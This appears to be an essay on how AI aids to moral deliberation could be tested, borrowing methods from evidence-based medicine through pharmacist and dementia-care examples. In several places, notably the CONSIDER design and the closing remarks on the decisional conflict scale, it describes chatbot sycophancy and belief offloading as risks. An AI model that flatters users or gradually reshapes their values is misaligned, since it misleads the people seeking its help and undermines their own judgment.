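# What an evidence base for AI-assisted moral deliberation would need to look like

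## AI aids to moral deliberation and how medicine came to test its treatments

An AI deliberation aid is an AI system that helps a person or group reason about what they morally ought to do, whether or not it was designed for that purpose. Some are research prototypes based on a worked-out theory of moral reasoning, while others are ordinary chatbots that people consult about right and wrong.

Suppose a hospital pharmacist notices that a colleague has twice signed for a stock check that never took place. The colleague is a friend, has a sick child at home and would probably lose the job if reported. The pharmacist types all this into a chatbot and asks whether to report it. After twenty minutes of discussion, the pharmacist decides to talk to the colleague first and feels relieved.

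It is hard to tell whether the conversation helped. The relief is poor evidence, since a flattering answer would have produced it too. A change of mind is also poor evidence, because people can change their minds for the worse. Nobody, including the pharmacist, can know what the pharmacist would have decided that evening without the chatbot.

These conversations are common enough to matter. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, found roughly 38,000 requests for personal guidance among about 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026. Ethics was one of nine subject areas. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real chatbot use, describes one group of conversations in which users asked "am I doing the right thing" about spending, dating, careers or substance use. They often replied to the AI's verdicts with "you're right" and "I'll do it", and adopted its moral language.

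Medicine once had the same trouble telling trusted treatments from ones that worked. Its solution is the closest existing model for testing AI deliberation aids, though the fit is imperfect.

### Four kinds of aid

The aids differ in what the user puts in and what comes out, and the pharmacist's question would go differently with each.

An artificial moral advisor makes a recommendation based on the facts and, usually, the user's own values. If the pharmacist ranks patient safety above loyalty, the advisor recommends reporting.

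A Socratic questioner responds to the user's provisional view with questions. In *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara calls such a system SocrAI and wants its continuous questioning to strengthen the user's own ability to evaluate moral beliefs. It might ask the pharmacist whether the missed checks could have hurt anyone, or whether a colleague who was not a friend would get the same patience. Lara developed an earlier version with Jan Deckers. According to *AI Moral Enhancement*, that version would supply empirical support, conceptual clarity, checks on the logic of an argument, reminders of the user's limitations and advice on carrying out a decision. It would also evaluate whether the user's judgment is ethically plausible, which reintroduces some moral content of the system's own.

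An opposing partner presents a serious case against the user's position, with no expectation that the two will compromise. *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype of this kind, called CONSIDER. A mediator, such as the Habermas Machine, takes in many people's written opinions and drafts a statement for the group to criticise and perhaps endorse. A mediator is of no use to the pharmacist alone, but it might help a department arguing over its reporting policy.

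A general-purpose chatbot can do any of these jobs, and may switch between them within a single conversation depending on what the user types. This makes it awkward to test, because a finding about a chatbot when it makes recommendations is rather weak evidence about the same chatbot when it only asks questions.

### The artificial moral advisor

Much of the debate goes back to *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, a proposal by the Oxford philosophers Giubilini and Savulescu (2017). *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor*, which presents a recent design built from several language models, still treats the 2017 proposal as foundational.

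Giubilini and Savulescu observe that people fall short of their own standards. Someone who cares about the environment may throw a cup into the wrong bin because they don't know what it is made of, and someone who cares about hens may buy eggs because of the picture on the box. People may lack information, let intuition and prejudice distort their judgment, or lack willpower. The proposal is aimed mostly at the first two problems.

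The advisor would be software that gathers information from its surroundings, models it according to the user's criteria, and reports which option best meets them. A map application already does this when someone searches for a cheap, decent restaurant nearby. If the user adds the criterion that the meat must not come from intensive farming, the same process produces moral advice. Few people could state their moral theory, so the software could ask them about particular cases, store the answers and work out rules that fit. It could also rank the alternatives by how closely they meet the user's criteria. A user who simply wants to be a good Catholic could choose a version that a Catholic expert had prepared.

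The philosophical model for the advisor is Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who knows every non-moral fact, can hold all of them in view at once, and is disinterested, dispassionate, consistent and otherwise a normal human being. The advisor keeps the disinterest, dispassion and consistency but drops Firth's claim that the observer speaks for everyone. Its verdicts take the form "if these are your principles, then you ought to do x", so a perfectly functioning advisor could tell two pharmacists with the same colleague but different principles to do opposite things.

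Giubilini and Savulescu's artificial moral advisor could serve a psychopath as well as a saint, so they add "moral filters", basic limits set by a panel of experts, such as a ban on advice to kill or steal. They defend the filters on practical grounds, arguing that liberal societies already enforce a few shared rules without settling whether morality is objective.

In *Artificial Moral Advisors*, Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022) doubt that the filters would work. A ban on racial discrimination, for example, might conflict with a user's wish to favour minority-owned businesses. Their larger objection is that the advisor needs a stable set of values to work from, while the psychological evidence they review suggests that people rebuild their priorities from one situation to the next. On that view, there is no moment free of bias at which a person could enter their true values. This seems the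 more damaging objection for anyone who hopes to grade the advice against what the user said beforehand, because the user's priorities would keep changing.

Giubilini and Savulescu's partial answer is that friction between advice and intuition is useful. Suppose a user enters utilitarian principles and the advisor recommends giving half of all income to charity. The user balks, and may then settle on giving a third, or decide that utilitarianism asks too much and drop it. Either way, the user has moved towards what philosophers call reflective equilibrium, a state in which principles and particular judgments fit together. But it is unclear whether the advisor has succeeded, and the proposal provides no way to decide. Giubilini and Savulescu come close to conceding this. The user judges the advice by the same moral criteria that went into it, and so has no independent standpoint.

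### From authority to counting

In early nineteenth-century Paris, the doctor François Broussais taught that all fevers came from inflamed organs and that leeches placed on the skin above the organ would treat them. He was highly regarded, and France imported 42 million leeches for medical use in 1833 alone, according to Alfredo Morabia's *The bloodletting controversy* (James Lind Library, 2004).

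Pierre Louis, another Paris physician, doubted the theory and went back to his case records. He picked out 77 patients who had the same well-defined pneumonia and had been in perfect health before it began. He then compared the 41 who were first bled in the first four days of the illness with the 36 who were first bled between the fifth and ninth days. The illness lasted three days less, on average, in the early group. Yet *An Essay on Clinical Instruction*, an early review, reports that 18 of the 41 patients in the early group died (44%), compared with 9 of the 36 in the late group (25%). Louis called this result "startling and apparently absurd".

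Much of the vocabulary of modern trials is easiest to learn from these 77 people. A *comparator* is what the comparison group receives. Louis's comparator was later bleeding. Since every patient in his analysis was eventually bled, his figures are evidence about timing and cannot directly show whether bleeding is worse than leaving the patient alone. Anyone who tested the pharmacist's chatbot would have to make a similar choice. They could compare it with no help at all, a page of professional guidance, or a talk with a sensible friend, and each comparison would answer a different question.

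An *outcome measure* is the result that a study records to judge whether a treatment worked. Louis had two, and they conflicted. Patients who were bled early had shorter illnesses, but more of them died. A doctor who had recorded only the length of the illness would have chosen to bleed patients early.

A *confidence interval* shows how far off an estimate could plausibly be through chance alone. The gap between Louis's death rates is 0.439 − 0.250 = 0.189, or about 19 percentage points. Its standard error, the typical size of the chance error, is given by the usual approximate formula √(p₁(1−p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1−p₂)/n₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the death rates and n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups. Here it is 0.106. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95% interval from about −2 to +40 points. (Over many repetitions, about 95 in 100 intervals calculated this way would contain the true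 difference.) The data are therefore compatible with early bleeding raising the death rate by as much as 40 points and also, just barely, with no difference at all. Morabia's reanalysis gives a p-value of 0.07, so if the timing made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about seven times in a hundred.

The interval accounts only for chance. Louis knew that his groups differed somewhat. Patients over fifty were nearly twice as numerous among those bled on the first day as among those bled later, which would raise deaths in the early group. The late group had also, by definition, survived long enough to be bled late, and may have been past the worst of the illness. Louis compared the severity of symptoms to check for this and found no difference.

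Louis wanted bigger groups. In *Recherches sur les effets de la saignée dans quelques maladies inflammatoires* (1835), he imagined five hundred patients "taken indiscriminately" for one treatment and five hundred for another. With the death rates he had observed, groups of that size would narrow the interval to between 13 and 25 points. But if doctors still decide whom to bleed early, the two groups can be as badly matched with a thousand patients as with 77.

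Critics objected that no two patients are the same. Louis replied that this was why counting was necessary, since nobody can assess each case with mathematical exactness and the comparison must therefore be between groups. People will raise the same objection about moral dilemmas, and Louis's reply applies there too as far as average effects go, though it does not settle what the pharmacist should do. One contemporary wrote in *Medical and Physiological Commentaries* that his scheme of counting was "immeasurably over-rated". Louis himself kept recommending bloodletting for severe inflammations even after seeing his figures. How much he changed practice is uncertain, because Broussais's theories had already lost support by the time the book came out.

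### Trials, and a name for the movement

The British epidemiologist Archie Cochrane ran his first trial as a prisoner of war, giving yeast or vitamin C to emaciated fellow prisoners with swollen limbs. The trial led to a supply of yeast for the prisoners, according to the Nuffield Trust's *Random reflections on the Cochrane half centenary* (2022). Three decades later, he argued in *Effectiveness and efficiency* (1972) that health services needed randomised trials to find out which treatments worked.

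C. J. Blunt's *Random Reflections* reproduces the core of Cochrane's argument. Cochrane rated clinical opinion low as evidence because it involves no measurement and "no attempt to discover what would have happened" without treatment. The pharmacist faces the same difficulty. Cochrane thought comparison groups were an improvement, but that they varied in quality and some were grotesque, such as the long-popular comparison of treated patients with people who had refused treatment.

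In a *randomised trial*, researchers use a numerical method that no doctor or patient controls to assign people at random to the treatment or the comparator. The groups then have no systematic tendency to differ in age, severity, temperament or any unrecorded factor. If their results later differ, the cause is either the treatment or chance, and researchers can calculate how likely chance alone would be to produce a difference that large. Blunt cautions that random assignment can still produce uneven groups, so researchers have to check them at the start.

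Cochrane also noted that small trials miss real effects, and that very large ones can detect differences too slight to matter. People who record results may see what they hope to see, so he recommended *blinding*, which means keeping anyone who could sway the result from knowing who received what. A double-blind trial normally blinds both the patients and the people assessing them. The pharmacist would know whether they had used the chatbot, but a panel grading their reasoning afterwards would not need to know.

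Cochrane also thought that some drugs had saved lives so plainly that they needed no trial. Gordon Guyatt, a physician at McMaster University in Canada, makes the same point about insulin for diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, in McGill Health e-News' *In conversation with Gordon Guyatt* (2023). Moral advice is unlikely to have such obvious effects.

Guyatt gave the movement its name. According to *Evidence-Based Medicine*, a short history by Zimerman (2013), Guyatt's mentor David Sackett had been teaching McMaster students to appraise research papers critically since 1978. In 1990 Guyatt took over the hospital training programme there and wanted to base it on the same approach. He first called this "scientific medicine", which outraged the basic scientists in his department. His second name for it, "evidence-based medicine", appeared in a short editorial in 1991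 that went unnoticed, and then in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in November 1992.

That second article, the Evidence-Based Medicine Working Group's *Evidence-Based Medicine*, illustrates the change with a case from a ward. A man of 43 has had a first seizure and wants to know whether he will have another. In "the way of the past", a junior doctor tells him, as her seniors told her, that the risk is high, and he leaves vaguely frightened. In "the way of the future", she spends half an hour and $2.68 on a literature search and can tell him that the risk is between 43% and 51% in the first year, and probably below 20% once he has gone eighteen months without a seizure. Her seniors were not exactly wrong, but they had no number, and she had no way to check what they told her.

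### Where the comparison fails

Louis and Broussais disagreed about what caused fevers and how useful leeches were, but they could still have agreed on which patients had died and that dying was the worse result. Medicine has usually been able to rely on this kind of agreement. Almost everyone thinks death and pain are bad, so counting them can settle a dispute between people who agree on little else.

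People who disagree about a moral question may also disagree about what counts as a good outcome. Two assessors could read the pharmacist's whole conversation, know everything that followed, and still judge the result differently. One might hold that the pharmacist should have reported the colleague at once, because patients come first, and the other that talking to a friend before going to the authorities is simple decency. More data would not settle their disagreement. The builders of AI deliberation aids also disagree about what counts as success. As Hohnen-Ford and colleagues point out, designers of depolarising chatbots look for a move towards the middle of an opinion scale, designers of group mediators for a statement that participants endorse, and designers of artificial moral advisors for better individual reasoning. A trial comparing these systems would need an outcome measure, and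 at least one team could reasonably reject whichever measure the organisers chose.

The contrast is one of degree, since patients also disagree, for instance over how much pain a few more months of life are worth. Guyatt admits that the 1992 article left out values and preferences, and he and his colleagues have insisted since 2000 that evidence alone is never enough to make a decision. But a drug trial can report deaths, strokes and side effects and leave each patient to weigh them. Researchers testing the pharmacist's chatbot would have to do much of that weighing before they could start counting outcomes.

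Moral disagreement also has limits. The two assessors could probably agree that the pharmacist should not base the decision on a false belief about the hospital's rules, or forget the patients who depend on the stock. How much of medicine's method can be applied to moral deliberation depends largely on how far such agreement extends.

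## What would make a moral decision better

Suppose a woman's father is 84, has dementia and has fallen three times since the spring. He has said for years that he wants to die in his own house, and he still says it. A doctor has found that he can no longer weigh the risks, so his daughter has legal authority to decide where he lives. She spends several evenings asking a chatbot whether it would be wrong to move him into a care home against his wishes, and then she moves him.

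To find out whether the chatbot helped, a researcher must be able to tell a better decision from a worse one, and there is no agreed way to do this.

### The missing check

In *#13 Sarah McGrath*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast, the Princeton philosopher Sarah McGrath explained why it is hard to tell whose moral advice is reliable. Anyone can check a weather app by going outside, and a customer who knows nothing about shoemaking can still tell which cobbler's shoes last. But Peter Singer, who judges actions by their effects on welfare, and Christine Korsgaard, who follows Kant, give conflicting answers to moral questions, and there is no similar way to check which of them is right. People can only compare the answers with their own moral judgment, which is what they wanted help with. *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages* (Sherman, 2014) quotes an earlier paper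 in which McGrath wrote that we have no "independent check, one not itself subject to significant controversy" on who is getting things right.

The credentials problem, as philosophers call it, is that a person has to recognise good moral advice to choose a good moral adviser, but someone who can do that reliably has little need of an adviser. Someone with poor judgment will tend to choose advisers who share the same mistakes. By contrast, people with a poor sense of direction can still find out whose directions get them to the station. Researchers who grade a chatbot's moral advice face the same problem as people choosing a moral adviser. If their judgment is bad, they will give bad advice high marks, and nothing in the trial will correct them.

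Scientists test theories against observations, and moral claims can be tested in a similar way against judgments about particular cases, such as the judgment that breaking a certain promise would be wrong. Cholbi (2018), in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory*, explains that this test is of limited use because people look for a moral expert when they have become unsure of such judgments. They are partly asking the expert what they ought to "observe", so the test fails in the cases where they need it. An aid could judge every easy case correctly and still be useless to the daughter. As Cholbi notes, nearly everyone already knows the moral presumptions against deceiving and harming people, so an adviser who knows them has not shown expertise.

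McGrath told Pierson and Gibert that ethics differs from other subjects only in degree, since unrest in a society, for example, is some evidence of injustice. We may also be able to spot moral mistakes without first identifying experts. Sherman reports that McGrath has accepted one historical case, in which abolitionists had good reason to think that profits from the slave trade had skewed their opponents' judgment. We have no independent proof that money distorts moral beliefs, but it distorts so many other beliefs that the inference is reasonable. So without an independent check, we can't score the daughter's decision against a known correct answer, but there may be other ways to assess it.

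### Whether evidence can settle what someone ought to do

An older objection is to "evidence-based ethics", the proposal that hospitals should base ethical decisions on the best research, as they do with treatments. Segerdahl (2015) writes that if a survey finds that most people support euthanasia, it would be a joke to conclude that euthanasia is probably right but that more studies are needed.

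*Evidence-based ethics?* (Goldenberg, 2005) discusses a procedure Jon Tyson proposed for deciding whether to treat extremely premature babies. The procedure classes treatment as mandatory, optional or unreasonable according to the survival and disability doctors expect, and the parents' values matter only when treatment is optional. It judges value for money using quality-adjusted life years, which count a year lived with a disability as less than a year without one. Tyson acknowledged that disabled people may rate their own lives more highly than others do, but proposed the procedure anyway. Goldenberg argues that using numbers like these builds in a moral judgment about disabled lives without anyone having to argue for it.

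Rivelli (2025), in *AIMED*, applies the same idea to AI. However many moral texts a model has trained on, somebody still has to choose among the conflicting frameworks in them, so its output can suggest options but not justify them. Yet Rivelli also wants anyone who adopts an AI-assisted proposal to monitor the results and revise it if they differ from what its supporters expected. Evidence therefore still matters on this view, provided that people first state what they hope the proposal will achieve.

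Strech (2008) makes the general argument in *Evidence-based ethics* that deriving an "ought" from facts alone is a fallacy, but that people avoid it if they first decide that an outcome matters and then use evidence to find out what produces it. Suppose people agree, before a trial begins, that it is bad to decide where a parent will live on the basis of a false belief about what care is available. The trial then finds that an aid reduces such beliefs. That finding and the earlier moral judgment together give people a reason to use the aid.

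The reply seems right, but it does not rule out Tyson's procedure, because Tyson had also chosen the outcomes in advance. His mistake was failing to argue for the weights he gave them. Anyone who tests a deliberation aid therefore has to pick a standard of success and defend it openly, and there are at least five to choose from.

### Agreement with experts or with most people

A researcher could send an account of the daughter's decision to a panel of clinical ethicists and ask whether they would have decided the same way. Agreement among people who have studied a question is good evidence in most subjects, and a panel could review hundreds of decisions.

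But it is not clear who belongs on the panel. Singer counts people as moral experts if they reason soundly, understand moral concepts, know the main theories and the facts, and have time to think. McGrath told Pierson and Gibert that a student who had paid attention in an introductory course would pass this test, and that professors who pass it easily still disagree about nearly everything. Rini's *Analogies, moral intuitions, and the expertise defence* discusses the claim that philosophical training makes people's moral intuitions more reliable. Defenders of this claim often compare philosophers with mathematicians and physicists, but outsiders have other ways of telling that experts in those subjects are usually right.

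Adopting a moral view on another person's word also seems odd. McGrath's example is a man who sees nothing wrong with eating meat but gives it up because his wife says it is immoral. In *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011), she treats this oddness as a puzzle for anyone who thinks moral questions have objective answers, because some people should then be better at finding them. According to *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*, moral deference is odd in the same way as deferring to an equal on any subject. If the ethicists are only the daughter's equals, their disagreement with her is no more evidence that she is wrong than that they are.

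Counting everyone's opinion avoids the need to choose a panel, but it creates a worse problem, because the majority may be wrong. Sherman discusses the suggestion that most people in history have probably found slavery acceptable. He doubts this, partly because the surviving record comes mainly from the powerful, but it would be strange if the wrongness of slavery depended on how many people accepted it.

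McGrath's best defence of expertise is a track record. If two people often disagree, and one usually comes round to the other's view after more thought or experience, that person has some reason to trust the other about whatever they still dispute. Such a record takes years to build, so in a trial, a panel of ethicists would be more useful for warning the daughter if members with very different outlooks all thought her decision indefensible. More likely they would split, some putting the father's safety first and others his lifelong wish.

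### Fit with the decider's own values

Perhaps the daughter's decision should be judged only by her own values. Decision researchers call a choice *values-congruent* when it is informed and matches what the chooser says matters most.

*Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants* (O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer, 2022) uses a standard of this kind. Its example is Flora, who is ordering lunch and cares about animals and the environment. She might know what she ought to order and have the roast beef anyway. She might misjudge what her values require by wrongly thinking, for example, that local beef has a smaller carbon footprint than imported salmon. Or she might come to doubt the values themselves. The paper concentrates on misjudgment, which an assistant could reduce without taking a view on what Flora ought to care about.

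As with Giubilini and Savulescu's advisor, improving the assistant would make a user with terrible values worse. O'Neill and colleagues accept this, and distinguish "individual value alignment" from "moral improvement". They reply that for people whose values are roughly on track, individual value alignment may also lead to moral improvement. No one knows how many people that covers. Another difficulty is that, by this standard, the father's wishes count only as much as his daughter happens to care about them.

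Users also can't easily tell whether an assistant is serving their values, because its designers decide which options appear and in what order, and users can't inspect most of those decisions. Researchers could detect a steady pull in one direction that no single user would notice if they recorded people's values before the conversation and compared many users. They would still face Liu and colleagues' objection that people's priorities keep shifting.

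A decision can fit someone's values without being much of an achievement. Suppose Flora's grandmother has lovingly cooked her a chicken. The assistant tells Flora to eat it, and she does without understanding why she should. This is *deference*, adopting a recommendation because an adviser gave it and not because of the reasons offered. O'Neill and colleagues think her action may have less moral worth, and that she will be no better prepared next time. If she often deferred, she might lose some of her ability to judge for herself, which is called moral deskilling.

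### Freedom from recognised errors

*How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, 2021) starts with a transplant surgeon who had a few minutes at three in the morning to decide which patient would get a kidney. He was groggy, had no time to read the charts and presumably liked some of his patients more than others. Nobody thinks this is a good way to decide. Ignorance, forgetfulness, confusion, excessive emotion and bias all distort moral judgment. Most people admit this, including many who deny that morality is objective, and they cite these faults when they criticise each other. A researcher who looks for these faults is therefore holding people to a standard they already accept.

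Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg also suggest how to show that an error made a difference. Researchers would ask people to choose between two patients, give them more information and then ask again. If someone changes their answer and agrees that the new information was relevant, the first answer depended on ignorance. To look for confusion, researchers could vary how many features of the patients they reveal, from three up to nine. If a feature carries great weight only when many others are shown, the person may have been overwhelmed or may have been responding sensibly to the extra context, and the experiment would not always show which. To test the daughter's decision for ignorance, researchers could tell her about a kind of home help she had never heard of and ask whether she still wants to move her father.

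Someone can be informed, consistent and badly wrong. Sherman considers an account on which many defenders of slavery knew the same facts as its opponents and did not contradict themselves. He replies that they also believed a great deal of misinformation about race. That may be an adequate answer for slavery, but McGrath has asked whether there is any current moral controversy in which one side so clearly depends on falsehood or bias, and the father's case certainly isn't one. People may also disagree about what counts as an error. The daughter's horror at leaving her father among strangers could cloud her judgment, or it could show her most clearly what the move would do to him.

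This is still the most useful of the five standards for a trial, because it requires so little agreement in advance. It can only show that someone decided badly, since a person who makes no errors may still reach the wrong decision. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg similarly treat what informed and impartial people would say as evidence of what is right, not as what makes it right.

### Effects on the people involved

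The father has to live with his daughter's decision, however well she reasoned. Researchers could track his injuries, mood and appetite, and her sleep. Almost every moral theory gives some weight to how people fare, and these outcomes are the closest thing moral advice has to the shoes made by McGrath's cobbler, which anyone can inspect.

Deciding where to stop counting consequences is harder. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg point out that judging a decision purely by its consequences requires knowing how every option affects everyone in the long run, and that anyone who looks only at certain people over a short period has to justify those limits. Six months of follow-up might show that the father fell less often, but it would probably miss a lasting quarrel between the daughter and her brother. Many people also think that overriding the father's wishes wrongs him even if he is healthier for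 it. Goldenberg's objection applies again when someone adds up the results, because that person must decide how much safety makes up for the loss of a home.

Researchers can partly address this by reporting each effect separately and letting readers weigh them. Bad luck can make a careful decision turn out badly, so the standard is unreliable for judging one daughter's decision. Luck matters less in a large randomised trial, because both groups should have about the same share of it.

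### What the decider thinks later

A year later, a researcher could ask the daughter whether she did the right thing. By then she would know how the move had gone, and nobody would be imposing outside values on her. This resembles McGrath's track record, with the daughter judging her own earlier decision.

People tend to come to accept decisions they cannot undo, and a reassuring chatbot might help them do it. The chatbot may also have changed the values by which the daughter now judges her decision. O'Neill and colleagues warn that using an assistant could unintentionally shift a person's core values. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues describe a gradual form of this called belief offloading, in which a system keeps summarising users' values and they slowly adopt its vocabulary. The daughter's approval would then partly reflect the chatbot's influence on her values.

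A comparison group helps, because people who decided without the chatbot will also have come to accept their decisions, but it doesn't help if the chatbot is better at soothing people. The interviewer could put the best case for the other choice to the daughter before asking for her verdict and, if she had changed her mind, ask what changed it. On McGrath's account, a change of view counts when it comes from further reflection, experience or discussion, so merely no longer worrying about the decision would not count.

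### Three versions of the daughter's decision

Three versions of the story make the standards easier to compare. In each, the daughter tells the chatbot at the start that she cares most about treating her father as he would have wanted, and next about his safety.

In the first version she moves him, wrongly believing that he does not qualify for paid help at home, and he turns out to enjoy the company. In the second she knows about the help, talks it over with her brother, decides that the nights are too dangerous and moves him. He is safe but asks every day to go home. In the third she has the same information and keeps him at home with carers. He is content for five months, then falls one night and dies.

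| Standard | Moved, on a false belief; he settles | Moved, well informed; he is unhappy | Kept at home, well informed; he dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Would object to how she decided | Probably split | Probably split |
| Her own values | Poor fit: she missed an option she would have preferred | Doubtful | Good fit |
| Recognised errors | One serious error | None obvious | None obvious |
| Effects | Good | Safer but miserable | Content, then a fatal fall |
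| Her later view | Glad, until she learns about the home help | Could go either way | Could go either way |

The first decision had the best effects of the three, but its decision process was the worst. The two well-informed decisions are opposites, and only fit with her values clearly separates them. That fit depends on how she happened to rank two things one evening.

By all five standards, she should be told about the home help before she decides. The ethicists would insist on telling her, she needs the information to act on her values, it corrects an error, it gives her an option that might suit her father better, and she would be upset to learn of it only afterwards. The standards are much closer on what her deliberation should have included than on where her father should live.

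### The goal problem

People who build deliberation aids must also decide what the tool should try to achieve, which Hohnen-Ford and colleagues call the goal problem. They compare it to the AI alignment problem, in which developers cannot specify precisely enough what people want, so the system pursues an imperfect substitute.

A depolarising chatbot would succeed with the daughter if she became less certain. A mediator would succeed if she and her brother endorsed the same plan, and an artificial moral advisor would succeed if she reasoned better from her own principles. Each could lead her to a different decision.

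Each target can also mislead. Someone who moves from 7 to 4 on a scale of opinions about immigration after talking to a chatbot may have reconsidered, may be tired, or may have given in to something that sounded authoritative. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues point out that the scale cannot distinguish these, and that a tool built to produce such movement may only weaken people's convictions.

Their prototype, CONSIDER, is instead meant to clarify the user's values through structured disagreement. They built it for what they call radical moral disagreements, such as those over abortion, where people's identities are at stake and there may be no principled middle position. The argument for this approach comes from John Stuart Mill, who gave three reasons for engaging with opposing views. The other side may be right. It may be wrong but hold part of the truth. And even if it is wholly wrong, people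 who never have to answer it end up holding their own view as "dead dogma", out of habit and without understanding it.

The user first picks a topic and narrows it to a concrete question. An AI agent asks what the user believes, why, and how strongly, then writes a summary for the user to correct. A separate agent uses the summary to create an opponent with core values, commitments it will not give up and a main reason for rejecting the user's position. The agent does this before the argument begins, so that the opponent is less likely to adopt the user's framing through *sycophancy*, an AI system's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its user beyond what is warranted. Another agent then argues the opponent's case and tries to establish whether the two sides disagree about facts or about which values should come first. Finally, other models map the agreements and disagreements and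 rate how far the user acknowledged uncertainty.

Sixteen experts tried CONSIDER in February 2026. The risks raised in their seminar include users holding more firmly to their existing views or treating the conversation as a contest to win. When Hohnen-Ford and colleagues described CONSIDER, they had not yet tested whether it clarifies anyone's values.

Even if it does, clarity is a limited goal. Mill's first two reasons are about truth, and a user could end up with a clear understanding of values they ought to give up. Clearer values make a values-congruent choice easier and remove some confusion, but they do little to meet the other standards. A tool like this might still help the daughter in a way the others would not, by arguing her father's side as well as he once could have.

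### Testing without a theory of morality

Metaethics is the study of what moral claims are and whether any are objectively true. A trial can't wait for philosophers to settle these questions, because they may never do so.

It may not have to wait, because under most metaethical theories people can make moral mistakes. Realists think that people can miss the moral facts. Constructivists think that correct answers come from a procedure of reasoning, and McGrath observed to Pierson and Gibert that some people would carry it out better than others. Even someone who believes that right and wrong depend entirely on each person's values can misjudge what those values require. All of them could want an aid that reduces error.

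This suggests a cautious rule, which counts one decision as better than another if it does better by at least one of the five standards and worse by none. If sᵢ(A) is the rating of decision A by standard i, then A is better than B if sᵢ(A) ≥ sᵢ(B) for every standard and sᵢ(A) > sᵢ(B) for at least one. People can apply this rule without deciding how much each standard is worth.

Requiring all five standards to agree leaves many pairs of decisions unranked. If the standards were independent and never produced ties, they would all favour the same decision in only one of every sixteen comparisons, or 2 × (½)⁵. Real standards overlap, so they would agree more often, but their agreement would be weaker evidence that the decision was better. A planter who bought slaves in 1800 could have had his neighbours' approval, acted on his own values and felt no regret at seventy. He would have met three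 of the standards, but all three would have reflected the same prejudice. The suffering of the people he bought and his false beliefs about race would have counted against him only if somebody had recorded them.

Agreement among the standards therefore means much more when some of the evidence comes from the people who stand to lose. In the daughter's case, that is mainly her father, who can no longer weigh the risks but can still say whether he is frightened or lonely. A trial that included people like him might find that an aid reduced families' false beliefs about care, helped them act on what they had said mattered, and left their parents no worse off. People with very different moral theories could accept that as an improvement and still disagree about whether the daughter should have moved her father.

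## Measuring moral decisions and the danger of proxy outcomes

Around 1900 Ernest Codman, a surgeon at the Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston, came to believe that hospitals did not know whether their treatments worked because nobody was checking. His "end result idea" was that a hospital should follow every patient long enough to learn whether the treatment had succeeded and, if it had not, ask why. He thought this was common sense (Donabedian, 1989, *The End Results of Health Care*).

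Codman kept a card for each patient. It listed the symptoms, the diagnosis that guided the treatment, the treatment, any complications, the diagnosis at discharge and the result each year until it was definite. If the result was not perfect, he chose a cause from a fixed list, which included poor skill, poor judgment, a wrong diagnosis and a disease nobody could have cured. He then published the results from his own small hospital. The hospital's *A Study of the "End Result" System* (1918) observed that surgeons often published tables of selected cases, but that no hospital was known to have published the result of every case it treated.

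Codman's colleagues were less impressed. In 1914 he resigned from Massachusetts General Hospital. The day he heard that it had accepted his resignation, he applied to return as surgeon-in-chief, arguing that his results were better than the other surgeons'. He was at least as critical of himself. Donabedian reports that Codman listed the conditions he would no longer treat because his results had been poor, including a type of collarbone fracture in young women who wore low-necked gowns.

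It would be easy to write most of a card for the pharmacist who asked a chatbot whether to report a colleague. It would record what the pharmacist believed about the missed stock checks, what the pharmacist decided and why, and what had happened to the colleague and the patients a year later. The line for the result, where Codman could write "well" or "dead", would be harder to fill in. Researchers have several ways to judge the result of a moral decision, but each leaves out something important.

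### Asking people about their own deliberation

Some European hospitals hold moral case deliberations, in which a facilitator leads staff through a difficult case for 45 to 90 minutes without telling them what to do. The Euro-MCD questionnaire is meant to measure what these meetings achieve. In *Moral competence, moral teamwork and moral action* (2020), de Snoo-Trimp, de Vet and colleagues cut the original 26 outcomes to 15 statements, and staff rate their agreement with each on a four-point scale.

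Six of the statements are about moral competence, such as recognising an ethically difficult situation, identifying the values at stake and speaking up. Five are about teamwork, such as whether colleagues respect each other's viewpoints and feel secure enough to share emotions. The remaining four are about moral action. They cover whether staff make a decision, base it on moral considerations, respond to the values of patients and families, and can justify the care to them.

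The original outcomes contained words like "more" and "better", as in "I listen more seriously to others' opinions". People found it hard to disagree with these, and most rated every outcome as important. The new statements describe how things are now, so researchers can ask staff about them before the meetings and again some weeks later, then calculate the change themselves. Chatbot companies could learn from this, because users who have just had a pleasant conversation will tend to say yes if asked whether it helped them think more clearly.

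The new wording does not solve the main problem, which is that people rate themselves. Improvement can lower the score. A pharmacist might start out confident in their ability to see other people's perspectives, realise during the conversation that they had never considered the patients, and honestly give themselves a lower rating afterwards.

The questionnaire also has no item on whether the care was good. De Snoo-Trimp and colleagues left this out because what counts as good care is what the staff are deliberating about. They ask only whether staff think they can justify their care, and they recommend that future studies ask patients which outcomes matter. When they published the new version, they had tried it only in a few interviews about its wording.

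The teamwork statements might be worth keeping, even though they seem irrelevant to someone consulting a chatbot alone. If the pharmacist starts taking every hard question to a chatbot, colleagues may hear fewer of them, and a fall in the teamwork score could be the first sign of that.

### Certainty and fit with values

Medicine's usual questionnaire for difficult choices is the decisional conflict scale, which the nursing researcher Annette O'Connor published in 1995. Patients respond to 16 statements about whether they feel sure what to choose, know the options, are clear about what matters to them, have enough support and are satisfied with the decision. Scores run from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning more conflict. Researchers often use the scale to test patient decision aids, the booklets and websites that help people choose between treatments.

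The scale is useful for finding people who are stuck because nobody has explained the options to them, but it is a dangerous measure of success for moral advice. The daughter deciding where her father should live may feel torn because he would lose something he values either way. Her score would probably fall if a chatbot told her she was a wonderful daughter and should trust her instincts, and it might rise if the chatbot made her think harder about her father's side. A trial that counted lower scores as success would therefore reward sycophancy.

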